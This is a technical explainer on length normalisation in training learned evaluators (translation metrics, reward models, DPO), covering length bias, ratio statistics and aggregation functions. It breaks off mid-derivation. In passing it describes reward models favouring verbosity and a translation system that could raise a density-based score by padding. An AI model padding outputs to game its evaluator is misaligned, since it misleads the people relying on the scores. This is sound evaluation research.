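# Length normalisation in the training of learned evaluators

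## What learned evaluators are, and how length gets into their scores

A learned evaluator is a model trained on human or machine judgments to score or rank text. Translation researchers use such models to compare translation systems without paying for new human ratings each time. Chatbot developers use them to supply the reward when they train a language model on preferences. Both groups have found that the scores depend partly on a text's length, even where length has nothing to do with quality. One remedy, length normalisation, divides some quantity by the length of the text during training. The choice of quantity depends on how the evaluator computes its score.

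### Kinds of evaluator

A regression metric predicts the number that a human rater would give. Google's MetricX family is typical. The model described in *MetricX-24* (Juraska, Deutsch and colleagues, 2024) reads a source text, a candidate translation and, where one exists, a reference translation, and outputs a single number. Training minimises the mean squared error between that number and the human score. Without a reference, the same model does quality estimation (QE), scoring the translation from the source text alone.

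The human scores that matter most here come from Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM). Professional translators mark each error and label its severity, and the score is the total penalty, so lower is better. *Experts, Errors, and Context* (Freitag, Foster and colleagues, 2021) set the weights that most later work uses: 1 for a minor error, 5 for a major one, 0.1 for a minor punctuation error, and 25 for a segment too garbled to annotate. A translation with one wrong name (major) and two clumsy phrases (minor) scores 5 + 1 + 1 = 7, whether it has ten words or two hundred.

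Freitag and colleagues saw the difficulty with long segments and told raters to mark at most the five worst errors in each, which also kept the score between 0 and 25. Human scores began to exceed 25 after the annual WMT evaluation campaigns moved from sentences to document-length segments, so Juraska, Domhan and colleagues (2025), in *MetricX-25 and GemSpanEval*, stopped clipping their metric's scores to that range.

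A reward model learns from comparisons. An annotator sees two responses to the same prompt and picks one, and the model learns to give the chosen response the higher score. In the usual design, which Huang, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *Post-hoc Reward Calibration*, set out, an extra layer on top of a language model turns its internal representation into one number r. Training then minimises the Bradley-Terry loss:

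loss = −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected)

Here σ is the logistic function, which turns the score difference into a probability that the chosen response wins. If the model scores the chosen response 2 and the rejected one 1, the difference is 1, the predicted probability is 0.73 and the loss is 0.31. If the scores are swapped, the probability drops to 0.27 and the loss rises to 1.31. Adding ten to both scores would not change the probability or the loss, so a reward of 0 has no special meaning, whereas an MQM score of 0 means that the raters found no errors.

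Two other kinds of evaluator have no separate scoring layer. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) trains a language model directly on preference pairs. The model's token probabilities, compared with those of a reference model, then give a score called the implicit reward. The other kind, a judge, is a language model that writes out some reasoning and ends with a verdict or a score. Some translation judges list the errors they find and the severity of each, and the MQM weights convert the list into a number.

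### Length bias, in both directions

Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Penalizing Length*, define length bias at a given length l as the evaluator's expected score minus the true quality:

Bias(l) = E[predicted quality] − true quality

The expectation is over all texts of length l, and higher scores mean better quality. For example, if translations have a true quality of 90 out of 100, and an evaluator gives them 90 on average at 50 words and 82 at 250 words, its bias is 0 at 50 words and −8 at 250. Length affects an evaluator's scores if they change with length while quality stays the same, so an evaluator that scored 8 points too low at every length would be harsh, but not because of length.

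Work on chat models often defines length bias in only one direction. For example, Kim, Oh and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF Through a Causal Lens*, define it as a tendency to give longer responses higher scores. *BiasReducer* (2026) also includes a preference for shorter responses, and this wider definition fits the evidence better.

In translation, learned evaluators mostly score longer texts too low. Zhang and colleagues ran a concatenation test on professional translations that they treated as error-free. They scored the first segment of each document, then the first two segments together, and so on up to five. Since the added text should contain no errors, an unbiased evaluator's score should stay level. All six evaluators scored the five-segment passages lower than the single segments in all ten language pairs. MetricX-24's scores in QE mode fell by 4 to 8 points on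 a 100-point scale, on which a minor error takes off 4 points. The translations may contain a few real errors, but hardly enough to explain such large and consistent drops.

Their second experiment gave a weaker and more mixed result. In this matched-paraphrase test, the evaluator scores a shorter and a longer translation of the same passage, which two bilingual annotators have judged equal in quality. An evaluator with no length bias should score each version higher half the time. MetricX-24 QE scored the shorter version higher in 56.4% of pairs for translations out of English and 51.9% for translations into English. A judge built on Gemini-2.5-Flash did so in only 40.6% and 42.2% respectively, so it tended to score the longer version higher. The penalty for accumulating text seems general among these evaluators, but the preference between two wordings of the same content depends on the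 evaluator.

Chat reward models have traditionally leaned the other way. When Shen, Zheng and colleagues (2023), in *Loose lips sink ships*, plotted reward against length for 4,000 model outputs, the reward climbed with length. The experiment that made the problem famous came the same year. Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, trained 7-billion-parameter models with PPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm, on three preference datasets: WebGPT (long-form question answering), Stack (technical questions) and RLCD (dialogue). Then they discarded the learned reward model and put in its place a formula that takes only length into account:

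R = 1 − |length / L − 1|

The reward peaks at a target length L, set between 120 and 250 tokens. Simulated annotators preferred a model trained on this reward to the model before preference training 56% of the time on WebGPT and 64% on RLCD. For a model trained on the learned reward, the figures were 58% and 63%.

This result needs careful interpretation because the simulated annotators were themselves language models and may favour length. Longer answers also did not win automatically, since picking the longest of eight samples from the original WebGPT model won only 48% of comparisons. The model trained on the length formula wrote much shorter WebGPT answers (118 tokens on average) than the one trained on the learned reward (230). Singhal and colleagues suspect that some of the improvement came from a standard penalty in the training objective for drifting too far from the starting model.

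Later work confirms that length bias has persisted, though its direction now varies between models. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models, including the leader on RewardBench 2, on school mathematics problems. Each problem came with a wrong answer, a concise correct answer (171 words on average) and a padded correct answer (477 words). An unbiased model should prefer the correct answer equally often in either form, but none of the five did. The oldest, built on DeBERTa, rewarded padding. Several newer ones penalised it, even ranking concise wrong answers above long correct ones. Fein and colleagues link this penalty to training data that developers had curated to remove the preference for verbosity.

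One of these overcorrected models still showed a positive correlation of 0.27 between reward and length across RewardBench 2, so a raw correlation is poor evidence of a bias's direction or of the harm it does. In *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026), every model favoured the longer candidate on a test of moral judgment, with each extra token adding 0.07 to 0.14 to the log-odds of winning. Yet adjusting for length changed accuracy by at most 0.03, because the candidates hardly differed in length.

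### Where the bias comes from

Length affects scores partly because of which texts end up in the training data. Zhang and colleagues grouped WMT translations into blocks of up to 500, 1,000 and 2,000 tokens and found that the share of flawless blocks shrinks as the blocks grow. This is expected, since if each segment has an 80% chance of being flawless and errors occur independently, a run of five is flawless only about a third of the time. A metric trained on such data can reduce its average error by predicting more mistakes for long texts, which will usually be right but will be wrong for long translations that happen to be good.

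Summing also ties scores to length. At a steady rate of one minor error per 50 words, a 50-word translation scores 1 and a 500-word translation scores 10. An evaluator that predicts 10 for the second is correct, but it is biased if length leads it to overestimate the total for a 500-word text without those errors. Implicit rewards are also sums, with one term per token, so a longer response's reward can end up further from zero.

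For reward models, the third source is the people or programs that choose between responses. Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF*, point to human raters who disproportionately favour longer outputs. Singhal and colleagues report that always picking the longer response matches 55.7% of the labels in WebGPT, 59.6% in Stack and 63.1% in RLCD. WebGPT's labels come from human annotators, Stack's from upvotes and RLCD's from an automatic procedure. A figure above 50% does not prove that anyone chose badly, because a longer answer may contain more information. Shen and colleagues therefore treat length as a confounder, since it is related to the content of the response and can also influence the label.

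Labels that only slightly favour longer responses can still produce rewards that strongly favour them. Among responses to the same prompt, Singhal and colleagues found correlations between reward and length of 0.72, 0.55 and 0.67 on the three datasets. The pairs that their reward models learned with confidence were mostly ones in which the longer response was preferred, and the most confident mistakes were on pairs in which the shorter response was preferred. When they rebalanced the RLCD data so that longer and shorter responses were preferred equally often, the correlation there fell only from 0.67 to 0.62, so something besides label balance contributed to it.

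### Three places to divide by length

Length normalisation can divide the training target by the length of the text. If a 140-word translation has an error score of 7, the evaluator learns to predict the error density, 7/140 = 0.05, instead of 7. Multiplying the prediction by the length converts it back to an ordinary error score. Zhang and colleagues retrained MetricX this way.

Length normalisation can also divide the **aggregated score** by the number of tokens. Suppose an evaluator gives every token a reward of 0.2. Summing the rewards gives a ten-token response a score of 2 and a twenty-token response a score of 4, while averaging them gives both a score of 0.2. With averaging, the Bradley-Terry loss compares averages instead of totals, which changes what the model learns from each pair.

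The third candidate is the **loss**. A judge that writes out its reasoning incurs a loss on each token, and if training adds these losses up, long pieces of reasoning affect the model's parameters more than short ones. Dividing the sum by the number of tokens corrects for this. But it adjusts for the length of what the judge writes, which need not follow the length of the text being judged, so there is no arithmetical reason why it should remove length bias from the verdicts.

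Two other remedies are easy to confuse with these. Some corrections adjust the scores after training without changing the evaluator. Huang and colleagues, for example, estimate the average reward at each length from a batch of scored responses and subtract it. Length penalties act on the model whose outputs the evaluator scores. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) subtracted a fixed amount per token from the reward while training a small Llama model. Its responses became shorter, but the model also grew overconfident and answered fewer factual questions correctly. The reward model had not changed, so shorter outputs from a trained language model do not prove that its evaluator has lost a bias.

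### Measuring an evaluator's accuracy

An evaluator that gave every text the same score would have no length bias but would be useless, so researchers also check scores against human judgments. In translation, they usually do this by comparing pairs of translations. Pairwise accuracy is the share of pairs that the evaluator puts in the same order as human raters. Because raters often score two translations equally, the current version, tie-calibrated pairwise accuracy, also gives credit for correctly predicted ties. It selects a threshold and treats two of the evaluator's scores as tied if they differ by less than that.

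For whole translation systems, the common measure is soft pairwise accuracy, which gives partial credit based on how closely the metric's statistical confidence that one system beats another matches the confidence from human ratings. If the human ratings give a confidence of 0.9 that system A beats system B and the metric gives 0.6, the pair earns 1 − 0.3 = 0.7. The segment and system measures produce very different numbers. Juraska and colleagues report that the main version of MetricX-25 reached 55.5% on individual segments and 85.8% on systems for English to German, so a one-point change is hard to interpret without knowing which measure it refers to.

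Preference benchmarks measure a reward model's accuracy, which is the share of prompts where it scores the preferred response above the rejected one. RewardBench has 2,985 such pairs across chat, safety and reasoning. The five models that Fein and colleagues tested on its successor, RewardBench 2, averaged 70.1%.

Length can affect this measure as well. In the test set that Zhao and colleagues used, the preferred response is the longer one in 58% of pairs, and an evaluator that always chose the longer response would score 100% on those pairs. Removing a length bias can therefore lower overall accuracy without making the evaluator a worse judge of content. To account for this, Zhao and colleagues report accuracy separately for pairs where the longer response is preferred and pairs where the shorter one is. Another option is a benchmark built from hard cases, such as the part of RM-Bench that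 *BiasReducer* uses, where the better answer is always the more plainly presented one.

To judge any proposal to divide by length, researchers need to know whether it reduces the evaluator's length bias and whether the evaluator still agrees with human judgment as well as it did before. For translation metrics, they can test both directly. In preference training, most published comparisons score the final language model, which gives only indirect evidence about the evaluator.

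## Theory: when dividing an error score by length isolates quality

### Errors at a constant rate

The case for dividing an error score by length rests on a simple model, in which a translator (human or machine) makes errors at a steady rate however long the text is. If λ is the number of errors per word and L is the number of words, then:

expected errors = λ × L

Dividing the error count by text length L recovers the error rate λ. If a translation system makes one error per 100 words, raters should find 0.5 errors on average in a 50-word text and 5 in a 500-word text. The density is 0.01 errors per word in both cases, so it reflects how well the system translates, while the raw count mostly reflects the length of the text. Severity weights don't change this, provided long and short texts have the same mix of minor and major errors. With an average weight of 2 points per error, both densities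 double.

The densities match only on average. If errors are rare and independent, the count follows a Poisson distribution, whose variance equals its mean. About 61% of the 50-word texts would then have no errors and a density of 0, while a single error would give a density of 0.02, twice the true rate. Fewer than 1% of the 500-word texts would have no errors, and about three-quarters would have densities between 0.005 and 0.015. Dividing by length therefore removes the effect of length on the average score but not on the spread of scores, so the density of one short text is weak evidence about its translator.

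Zhang and colleagues rely on the constant-rate model when they retrain MetricX. They justify it by stating that error density in the human annotations varies little with segment length.

### A fixed cost per text

The model does not hold if the number of some errors is independent of length. Suppose that every text also contains one error regardless of length, such as a wrong form of address in the opening line. The expected count becomes 1 + 0.01L, which is 1.5 errors for 50 words and 6 for 500. The densities are then 0.03 and 0.012, so the longer text looks two and a half times better, although the translator's error rate has not changed. If every text contains c such errors, the density is λ + c/L, and the second term shrinks as the text grows.

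To train MetricX-24, Juraska and colleagues added synthetic bad translations of kinds that the metric had tended to miss, and gave most kinds a fixed score regardless of length. A good translation without its final punctuation mark scores 1, and a fluent text unrelated to the source scores 25. Dividing by length would give the missing punctuation mark an error density of 0.1 in a ten-word text and 0.005 in a 200-word one. The unrelated text would get 2.5 or 0.125, although the longer version is hardly twenty times better. These examples are rare (about one in 5,000 for each kind in the final training stage), so they would do little damage. The rule that raters mark at most five errors per segment may matter more. Once a segment has reached that limit, every further word lowers its error density, however many errors the extra words contain.

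Density can also make longer texts look worse than they are. Some errors exist only between sentences, for example when a translator renders the same technical term in two ways. A single sentence cannot contain such an error, and longer texts offer more opportunities for one. If raters mark these errors, the number of errors per word rises with length.

### What statisticians found wrong with ratios

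Medical researchers often divide one measurement by another to remove the second's influence, as when they divide metabolic rate by lean body mass. *Statistical considerations regarding the use of ratios to adjust data* (Allison, Paultre and colleagues, 1995) shows when this works. If the two quantities have a straight-line relationship, division removes the denominator's influence only when the line passes through the origin. For error scores, this means a text of zero length must have an expected score of zero, which is impossible if every score includes a fixed amount that doesn't depend on length.

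Their example shows how easily the method fails. They constructed ten pairs of numbers, X and Y, with no correlation between them. The intercept of the fitted line was 2.19, which was not significantly different from zero on a standard test (p = 0.061), so a researcher might have thought division safe. Yet dividing Y by X produced a ratio that had a correlation of −0.675 with X.

One of their remedies is to subtract the intercept before dividing. In the example with one fixed error, (1.5 − 1)/50 and (6 − 1)/500 both give the correct rate of 0.01. This is awkward for individual texts, because a flawless text would get a negative density.

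Allison and colleagues also advise strongly against ratios for scores that have no fixed zero. MQM scores do have one, but the first training stage of MetricX-24 uses direct assessments, in which raters give an overall mark from 0 to 100. Juraska and colleagues standardise these marks for each rater, so that 0 means roughly average for that rater. Dividing such a score by length would pull the scores of long texts towards the average, whether the texts are good or bad. The rewards of a Bradley-Terry model have the same problem because their zero is also arbitrary. Adding ten to every reward would add 0.2 to the ratio for a 50-word response and only 0.02 for a 500-word one.

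Another difficulty arises when two ratios share a denominator. Karl Pearson described it in 1897 and called the result spurious correlation. The textbook *An Introduction to the theory of statistics* illustrates it with measurements of three bones, grouped in threes at random. The measurements are unrelated, but dividing two of them by the third produces ratios with a positive correlation, probably near 0.5, because both ratios rise when the third bone is small.

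Correlating an evaluator's predicted densities with human densities can overstate their agreement, because both are divided by the same length. In Pearson's approximation, the correlation depends on how much each quantity varies relative to its mean. If unrelated human and predicted scores each vary by 10% and length varies by 20%, the two sets of densities will have a correlation of about 0.8. Converting both back to raw scores does not fully solve the problem. An evaluator that predicted a density of 0.01 for every text would give 500-word texts ten times the error score of 50-word texts, and human totals would often be higher for the longer texts too. A safer check compares translations of the same source, which usually have similar lengths.

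Kronmal (1993), in *Spurious Correlation and the Fallacy of the Ratio Standard Revisited*, goes further than Allison and colleagues and recommends avoiding ratios in regression analyses, as either the outcome or a predictor. That advice is for researchers who want to draw conclusions from regression coefficients. An evaluator only has to predict well, and a neural network that reads the whole text can in principle learn that density falls with length when part of the error score is the same at every length. The warning applies more strongly to density as a final measure of quality than as a training target.

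A system's average error density depends on whether texts or words are weighted equally. Suppose a system produces a 50-word text with 2 errors and a 500-word text with 5. Weighting the texts equally means averaging their densities, 0.04 and 0.01, which gives 0.025. Weighting the words equally means dividing all 7 errors by all 550 words, which gives 0.013. Zhang and colleagues object to averaging raw MQM scores because long segments then dominate the average for the whole test set. Averaging densities avoids that but gives a caption as much influence as a long article.

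### Testing whether errors are proportional to length

Researchers need not assume proportionality. A count regression keeps the raw number of errors as the outcome and puts length on the other side of the equation:

log(expected errors) = log L + quality terms

The quality terms might include the translation system and the type of text. The log L term is an offset, a predictor whose coefficient is fixed at 1. Taking exponentials gives expected errors = L × rate, which is the constant-rate model again. Because the model uses observed counts without dividing them, it can include texts with no errors, and it gives short texts no more influence than is justified under a Poisson distribution.

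To test the assumption, a researcher can let the data determine the coefficient:

log(expected errors) = γ log L + quality terms

If γ is close to 1, errors are roughly proportional to length. If γ is below 1, errors grow more slowly than length, so dividing by L overcorrects and favours longer texts. If γ is above 1, errors grow faster than length, and dividing by L favours shorter texts. In the example with one fixed error, the expected count rises from 1.5 to 6, a factor of four, while length rises by a factor of ten. Therefore γ = log 4 / log 10, or about 0.60, and dividing by L^0.60 would give the two texts the same expected score.

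Allison and colleagues discuss the same idea for ratios in general. Body mass index, for instance, divides weight by the square of height. They add that there may be no single exponent that describes the data well. No single exponent fits the fixed-cost model, because its slope is shallow for short texts and approaches 1 for very long ones.

MQM scores are weighted totals rather than counts, so a careful analysis would fit minor and major errors separately or allow for extra variance. It would also have to separate length from difficulty. If the long documents in a test set are legal contracts and the short ones are social media posts, γ partly measures the difference between contracts and posts. The scores also include only the errors that raters marked, so γ could fall below 1 because raters tire or reach the five-error limit, even if the translator's true error rate stays constant.

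### What the division does to a squared loss

Changing the target from a raw score to a density also changes how much each training example counts. Let y be the human error score, L the length and d the density that the evaluator predicts. Converting the prediction back to a raw score gives ŷ = d × L. The squared loss on density is then:

(d − y/L)² = (ŷ − y)² / L²

Training on density is equivalent to training on the raw score and weighting each text by 1/L², where L is its length in words. A 1-point mistake in predicting the raw score adds 0.0004 to the loss for a 50-word text and 0.000004 for a 500-word text. If the mistakes are the same size, a thousand 500-word documents have as much influence on training as ten 50-word paragraphs.

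Whether that weighting is sensible depends on how noisy the human scores are at each length. The most efficient weight is the inverse of the variance, so noisier examples count for less. Under the constant-rate model with independent errors, the variance of the count is λL, so the most efficient weight is proportional to 1/L. Under this model, squared loss on density therefore gives 50-word texts ten times too much influence relative to 500-word texts.

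A weight of 1/L² is also right under some conditions. Translations differ in quality in ways an evaluator cannot fully predict. If the unexplained part of the error rate has a standard deviation of s, it adds s²L² to the variance of the raw score. With an average rate of 0.01 and s = 0.005, this term exceeds the Poisson term above 400 words. The ideal weight is closer to 1/L below that length and closer to 1/L² above it. If raters instead disagree by about a point regardless of length, all texts should have equal weight.

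| Main source of noise in the raw score | Variance grows with | Efficient weight | Weight of a 50-word text relative to a 500-word one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater disagreement of fixed size per text | nothing | equal | 1 |
| Independent errors at a constant rate | L | 1/L | 10 |
| Unexplained differences in error rate between texts | L² | 1/L² | 100 |

The derivation holds only for squared loss. MetricX-24 uses squared loss, so the derivation would apply to that model if it were trained on a density target. Zhang and colleagues do not name the loss for their retrained version. If they kept squared loss, they changed both the target and the weighting, and either could explain their results. Training on density with each example's loss multiplied by L² could separate the two effects, because it restores the original weighting exactly. Multiplying by L instead would give the Poisson weighting.

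With unlimited data and capacity, an evaluator trained on squared loss would make the same predictions whether it was trained on densities or raw scores, once the predicted densities were multiplied by L. Such an evaluator predicts the average score of all texts that look identical to the one it is given. These texts have the same length, so their average density multiplied by L equals their average raw score. Weighting by length does not change this, because texts of the same length receive the same weight.

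Any benefit must therefore come from the imperfections of real training. An evaluator trained on limited data tends to predict typical values of its target when its predictions are uncertain. If it is trained on raw scores, it has to learn separately that typical scores are higher for longer texts, and it may overestimate this relationship or extend it to lengths it has rarely seen. If it is trained on density, it can use one typical value for every length, provided that the constant-rate model roughly holds.

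### Converting densities back to scores

Falling back on a typical density can also produce larger errors on longer texts, because converting a predicted density to an ordinary MQM score multiplies any mistake by length. If the evaluator assigns a flawless text a density of 0.002 points per token, the converted score is 0.2 points at 100 tokens and 1.0 at 500, the equivalent of one minor error.

On the 100-point scale that Zhang and colleagues use for the concatenation test, the extra 0.8 points are a drop of 3.2, nearly as large as the smallest drop that the original MetricX-24 showed. To keep the drop below one point on that scale as text grows from 100 to 500 tokens, a density-trained evaluator would have to estimate the density of flawless text to within about 0.0006 per token. So an evaluator could show almost no length bias in its densities and still fail the concatenation test after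 conversion.

The squared loss penalises a density mistake of 0.002 equally in a short text and in one five times as long, although the resulting mistake in the total error score is five times larger for the longer text. Users who need accurate totals for long documents might prefer a loss that gives those documents more weight. This would make little difference to users who only want to rank translations of similar length.

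### Why an accurate evaluator may still predict more errors

It is reasonable for even a well-trained evaluator to predict more errors in longer texts. This argument is based on probability, not a published finding. In the earlier translation example, each segment has an 80% chance of being flawless. If every other segment contains one minor error, an evaluator that could not detect errors at all would minimise its squared loss by predicting the average, which is 0.2 points for one segment and 1.0 for five. An evaluator that detected every error would predict 0 for a flawless passage of any length.

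Real evaluators fall somewhere between these two. If an evaluator notices 80% of errors and never raises a false alarm, a segment that looks clean to it still has about a 5% chance of containing an error it missed (0.04 out of 0.84). Its best prediction is therefore 0.05 points for one such segment and 0.24 for five. These predictions are correct on average over all the texts that look clean to it, but the concatenation test uses only texts that really are clean. On those texts, the evaluator predicts a higher error score for longer texts of the same true quality, which is length bias by definition.

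Zhang and colleagues accept that a small decline would be reasonable but consider the drops they measured too large to explain this way. The arithmetic partly supports them. MetricX-24's drop of 4 to 8 points corresponds to 1 to 2 MQM points over four added segments, or 0.25 to 0.5 points per segment. In the example, even the evaluator that detects nothing would add only 0.2 per segment. But machine translations in the training data may have a higher error rate than one minor error in five segments. An evaluator that learned a higher average from them and applied it to professional translations would show a larger drop.

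Zhang and colleagues also found that MetricX-24's scores fell less as passages grew when the metric received a reference translation. They suggest that the reference indicates how long a good translation should be. The base-rate argument predicts the same result, because a reference also leaves the evaluator less uncertain about whether there are errors. The argument fits a second experiment less well. When they inserted a major error into the first segment, MetricX-24's QE scores changed less as clean segments followed. If the metric added an average number of errors for each new segment, the inserted error should not have affected how much the scores changed. If the error raised the metric's estimate of errors in later segments, the scores should have fallen faster. So base rates can explain at most part of the pattern.

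Dividing the target by length would not remove this part, because a perfect learner makes the same predictions either way. Giving the evaluator more information about each text, such as a reference, can reduce it, and so can training on texts whose error rates resemble those of the texts it will score. A metric that learned its base rates from older, weaker translation systems will predict too many errors for a strong new one, and the excess will grow with length.

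### Longer through more words or more content

Search engine researchers faced a similar problem. A document that often mentions a query word is probably relevant to the query, but long documents mention most words more often. Robertson and Walker (1994), in *Some Simple Effective Approximations to the 2–Poisson Model for Probabilistic Weighted Retrieval*, distinguished two reasons why a document might be long. The verbosity hypothesis is that a long document covers the same material as a short one in more words. The scope hypothesis is that it covers more material, and in the extreme case is a string of unrelated short documents. They thought real collections contain a mixture of both.

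Verbosity leads to the constant-rate model. Each word of a long document has the same chance of being the query word as each word of a short one, so the expected count is proportional to length. Robertson and Walker used this to adjust the contribution of a query word:

contribution = tf / (k × d/Δ + tf) × weight of the word

Here tf is the number of times the word occurs, d is the document's length, Δ is the average length in the collection and k is a constant. Values of k between about 1 and 2 worked well. With k = 1, a word that occurs twice in a document of average length contributes 2/3 of its weight. If a wordier author takes twice the space and uses the word four times, the contribution is still 4/6, or 2/3.

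Length normalisation can understate a document's relevance when the document is long because of its scope. Suppose a relevant article of average length uses the word four times, which contributes 4/5 to its score. If an editor binds it together with nine unrelated articles of the same length, the contribution drops to 4/14, although the relevant article is still complete. Robertson and Walker regarded splitting such documents into passages as the obvious response. *A Study of Retrieval Models for Long Documents and Queries* later formally analysed the two reasons for normalising and found that most of the retrieval methods it reviewed did not model both correctly.

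In translation, dividing by length is fair when a text is longer because its source has more content, since more content offers more opportunities for error. The concatenation test lengthens texts in this way, whereas the matched-paraphrase test varies only the wording. Suppose two translations of the same paragraph, one of 50 words and one of 70, both get a name wrong, a major error worth 5 points. Their error densities are 0.10 and 0.07 points per word, so the wordier translation looks better even though both misinform readers equally. A translation system optimised for low density could therefore improve its score by padding.

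Converting density back to a raw score removes this advantage if the predicted densities are accurate. If the evaluator predicts the same density for both, say 0.08, the conversion produces 4.0 and 5.6, so the shorter version gets the better score. Dividing by the length of the source text avoids both problems when candidates share a source, because the divisor is the same for each. It does not help with comparisons across sources, where some languages need more words than others for the same content.

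When length has mixed causes, full division and no division can both be wrong. Singhal, Buckley and Mitra (1996), in *Pivoted Document Length Normalization*, developed a compromise for search. They sorted about 742,000 documents by length into groups of a thousand and compared two curves, one showing how often a relevant document came from each group and the other how often the search system retrieved one from it. The usual normalisation retrieved short documents more often than their relevance justified and long documents less often. To correct this, they replaced the divisor with a mixture:

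new divisor = (1 − slope) × pivot + slope × old divisor

The researchers set the pivot, a constant, to the average divisor in the collection. A slope of 1 keeps the old normalisation, while a slope of 0 divides every document's score by the same number, which has the same effect as no normalisation. The best slopes were 0.75 on one set of 50 queries and between 0.65 and 0.70 on another set of 150. At these values, average precision, a standard measure of search quality, was about 12% higher than with the old divisor. A slope chosen on the larger set still improved average precision by 10.7% on the smaller one, so the benefit was not limited to the queries used to choose the slope.

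The numerical values of these slopes do not carry over to error scores, because the old divisor grew more slowly than length, roughly as the number of different words raised to the power 0.6. The form of the correction does carry over, and it corrects exactly for the constant term in the expected number of errors. In the example with expected errors of 1 + 0.01L, a pivot of 275 words (the average of 50 and 500) and a slope of 0.733 give divisors of 110 and 440. The two texts then get the same score, since 1.5/110 and 6/440 are both about 0.0136, whereas full division by length made the longer text look two and a half times better. The slope of 0.733 is close to the best slopes in the search experiments only by coincidence.

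Singhal, Buckley and Mitra wanted the chance of retrieval at each length to match the chance of relevance, rather than to be independent of length. Similarly, an evaluator's average score at each length should match the average human score at that length. This is a different goal from giving error-free text the same score at every length, and it makes the correction only as good as the human judgments used to fit it. According to *Revisiting the Relationship between Document Length and Relevance*, earlier evidence that longer documents are more likely to be relevant was an artefact of test collections in which assessors had not judged every document. Translation ratings carry a similar risk. If raters stop marking after five errors, a slope fitted to their scores will partly reflect that limit.

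## Theory: summing or averaging token rewards in preference training

### One score from many tokens

Preference labels apply to whole responses, but some evaluators give a reward to every token, which is a word or a piece of one. To train such an evaluator, developers must combine the token rewards into one score e for each response. The Bradley-Terry loss then compares the two scores:

loss = −log σ(e_chosen − e_rejected), where e = f(r₁, r₂, …, r_T)

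Here T is the number of tokens and f is the aggregation function. Sum aggregation adds the rewards, and average aggregation divides their total by T.

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Preference-grounded Token-level Guidance for Language Model Fine-tuning*, trained an evaluator of this kind, with token rewards between 0 and 1. They note that summing comes from robotics, where researchers train robots to stand or walk for as long as possible. A longer run is better in that setting, but a longer summary may not be better. In their example, one response has 5 tokens and the other has 15, and every token gets a reward of 1. The sums are 5 and 15, so the Bradley-Terry model gives the longer response a probability of over 99.99% of being preferred.

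Their averaged score multiplies each average by C, the mean length of the responses under comparison:

e_avg = (C / T) × (r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T)

In the example, C is 10 and both responses score 10, since (10/5) × 5 = (10/15) × 15. Multiplying by C keeps averaged scores on roughly the same scale as sums, so developers need to retune less when they switch. The multiplication cannot change which response in a pair scores higher, but it makes the same per-token lead count for more in longer pairs. A lead of 0.1 per token gives a score difference of 50 if C is 500, but only 1 if C is 10.

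### When the sum favours length

Summing favours longer responses if all token rewards are positive, because every extra token then adds to the score. If all of them are negative, summing favours shorter responses. For rewards of mixed sign, some algebra splits the difference between two sums into two terms:

difference in sums = C × (a₁ − a₂) + ā × (T₁ − T₂)

Here a₁ and a₂ are the average token rewards of the two responses, ā is the midpoint of those averages, and C is again the mean length. The first term is the difference between the two responses' averaged scores, as Yang and colleagues define them, so averaging removes exactly the second term, the typical token reward multiplied by the length gap. That term is small if token rewards are close to zero on average.

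Summing token rewards does not necessarily bias an evaluator towards longer responses if the rewards can be negative, but it makes a length preference easy to learn. Adding 0.1 to every token reward in the example would widen the gap between the sums from 10 to 11, while the averages would rise equally and their gap would stay at zero. If annotators slightly favour longer responses, training can fit that preference by raising all token rewards a little.

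Averaging removes this way of rewarding length, but others remain. A neural network can detect each token's position in the response. If it learns to give later tokens higher rewards, longer responses will have higher averages too.

### Judging a response by its best or worst part

Yang and colleagues also propose a soft maximum and a soft minimum:

soft maximum = C × τ × log(exp(r₁/τ) + … + exp(r_T/τ))

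soft minimum = −C × τ × log(exp(−r₁/τ) + … + exp(−r_T/τ))

The temperature τ controls how strongly the best or worst token dominates. When τ is small, the result is close to C times the true maximum or minimum. One task was to write short prompts that help a language model classify news articles. The maximum suits this task because a single word such as "Category" may help more than several mediocre ones. The minimum suits texts that one bad part can ruin, such as medical advice with a single wrong dose.

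| Aggregation | Score of the 5-token response | Score of the 15-token response | Assumption about quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 5 | 15 | Every part adds its own value |
| Average, times C | 10 | 10 | A response is as good as its typical part |
| Soft maximum, τ = 2 | 42.2 | 64.2 | One excellent part can carry a response |
| Soft minimum, τ = 2 | −22.2 | −44.2 | One bad part can spoil a response |

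The last two rows apply the formulas to the same example, at the temperature Yang and colleagues used. They introduced both functions to reduce length bias, but each formula contains a sum over tokens, which adds or subtracts a term proportional to log T. With rewards between 0 and 1 and τ = 2, the soft maximum always ranks a response higher if it is more than 1.65 times as long as its rival. This made no difference for the classification prompts, which all had five tokens, but it could for summaries. Replacing the sum inside the logarithm with an average would remove the extra term.

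No aggregation function is right for every task. In *Segmenting Text and Learning Their Rewards for Improved RLHF in Language Model*, Yin, Yang and colleagues (2025) describe the choice of function as an assumption about how the quality of a response's parts relates to people's preference for the whole, and recommend choosing separately for each task and dataset. They used averaging after reading their own preference data, in which the preferred responses had better parts on average. Their evaluator scores short phrases instead of tokens, so it divides the total reward by the number of phrases.

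Yin and colleagues average the phrase rewards only while training the evaluator. When they then train a language model against it, they maximise the sum of the phrase rewards, which could again depend on length. Before summing, they subtract the average reward for phrases at a similar point in a response, so a typical phrase is worth about zero. A model that writes better phrases than usual can still increase its total reward by writing more of them.

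### DPO's implicit reward is a sum

DPO has no separate evaluator, so its sum comes from the language model's own probabilities. The derivation by Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, starts from the usual goal of preference training: to maximise the reward, minus a penalty of strength β for drifting from a reference model, usually the model before preference training. For any reward r, the best model has this form:

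π(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) × exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

Here π(y|x) is the probability that the model gives response y to prompt x, π_ref is the same for the reference model, and Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives the reward:

r(x, y) = β log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) + β log Z(x)

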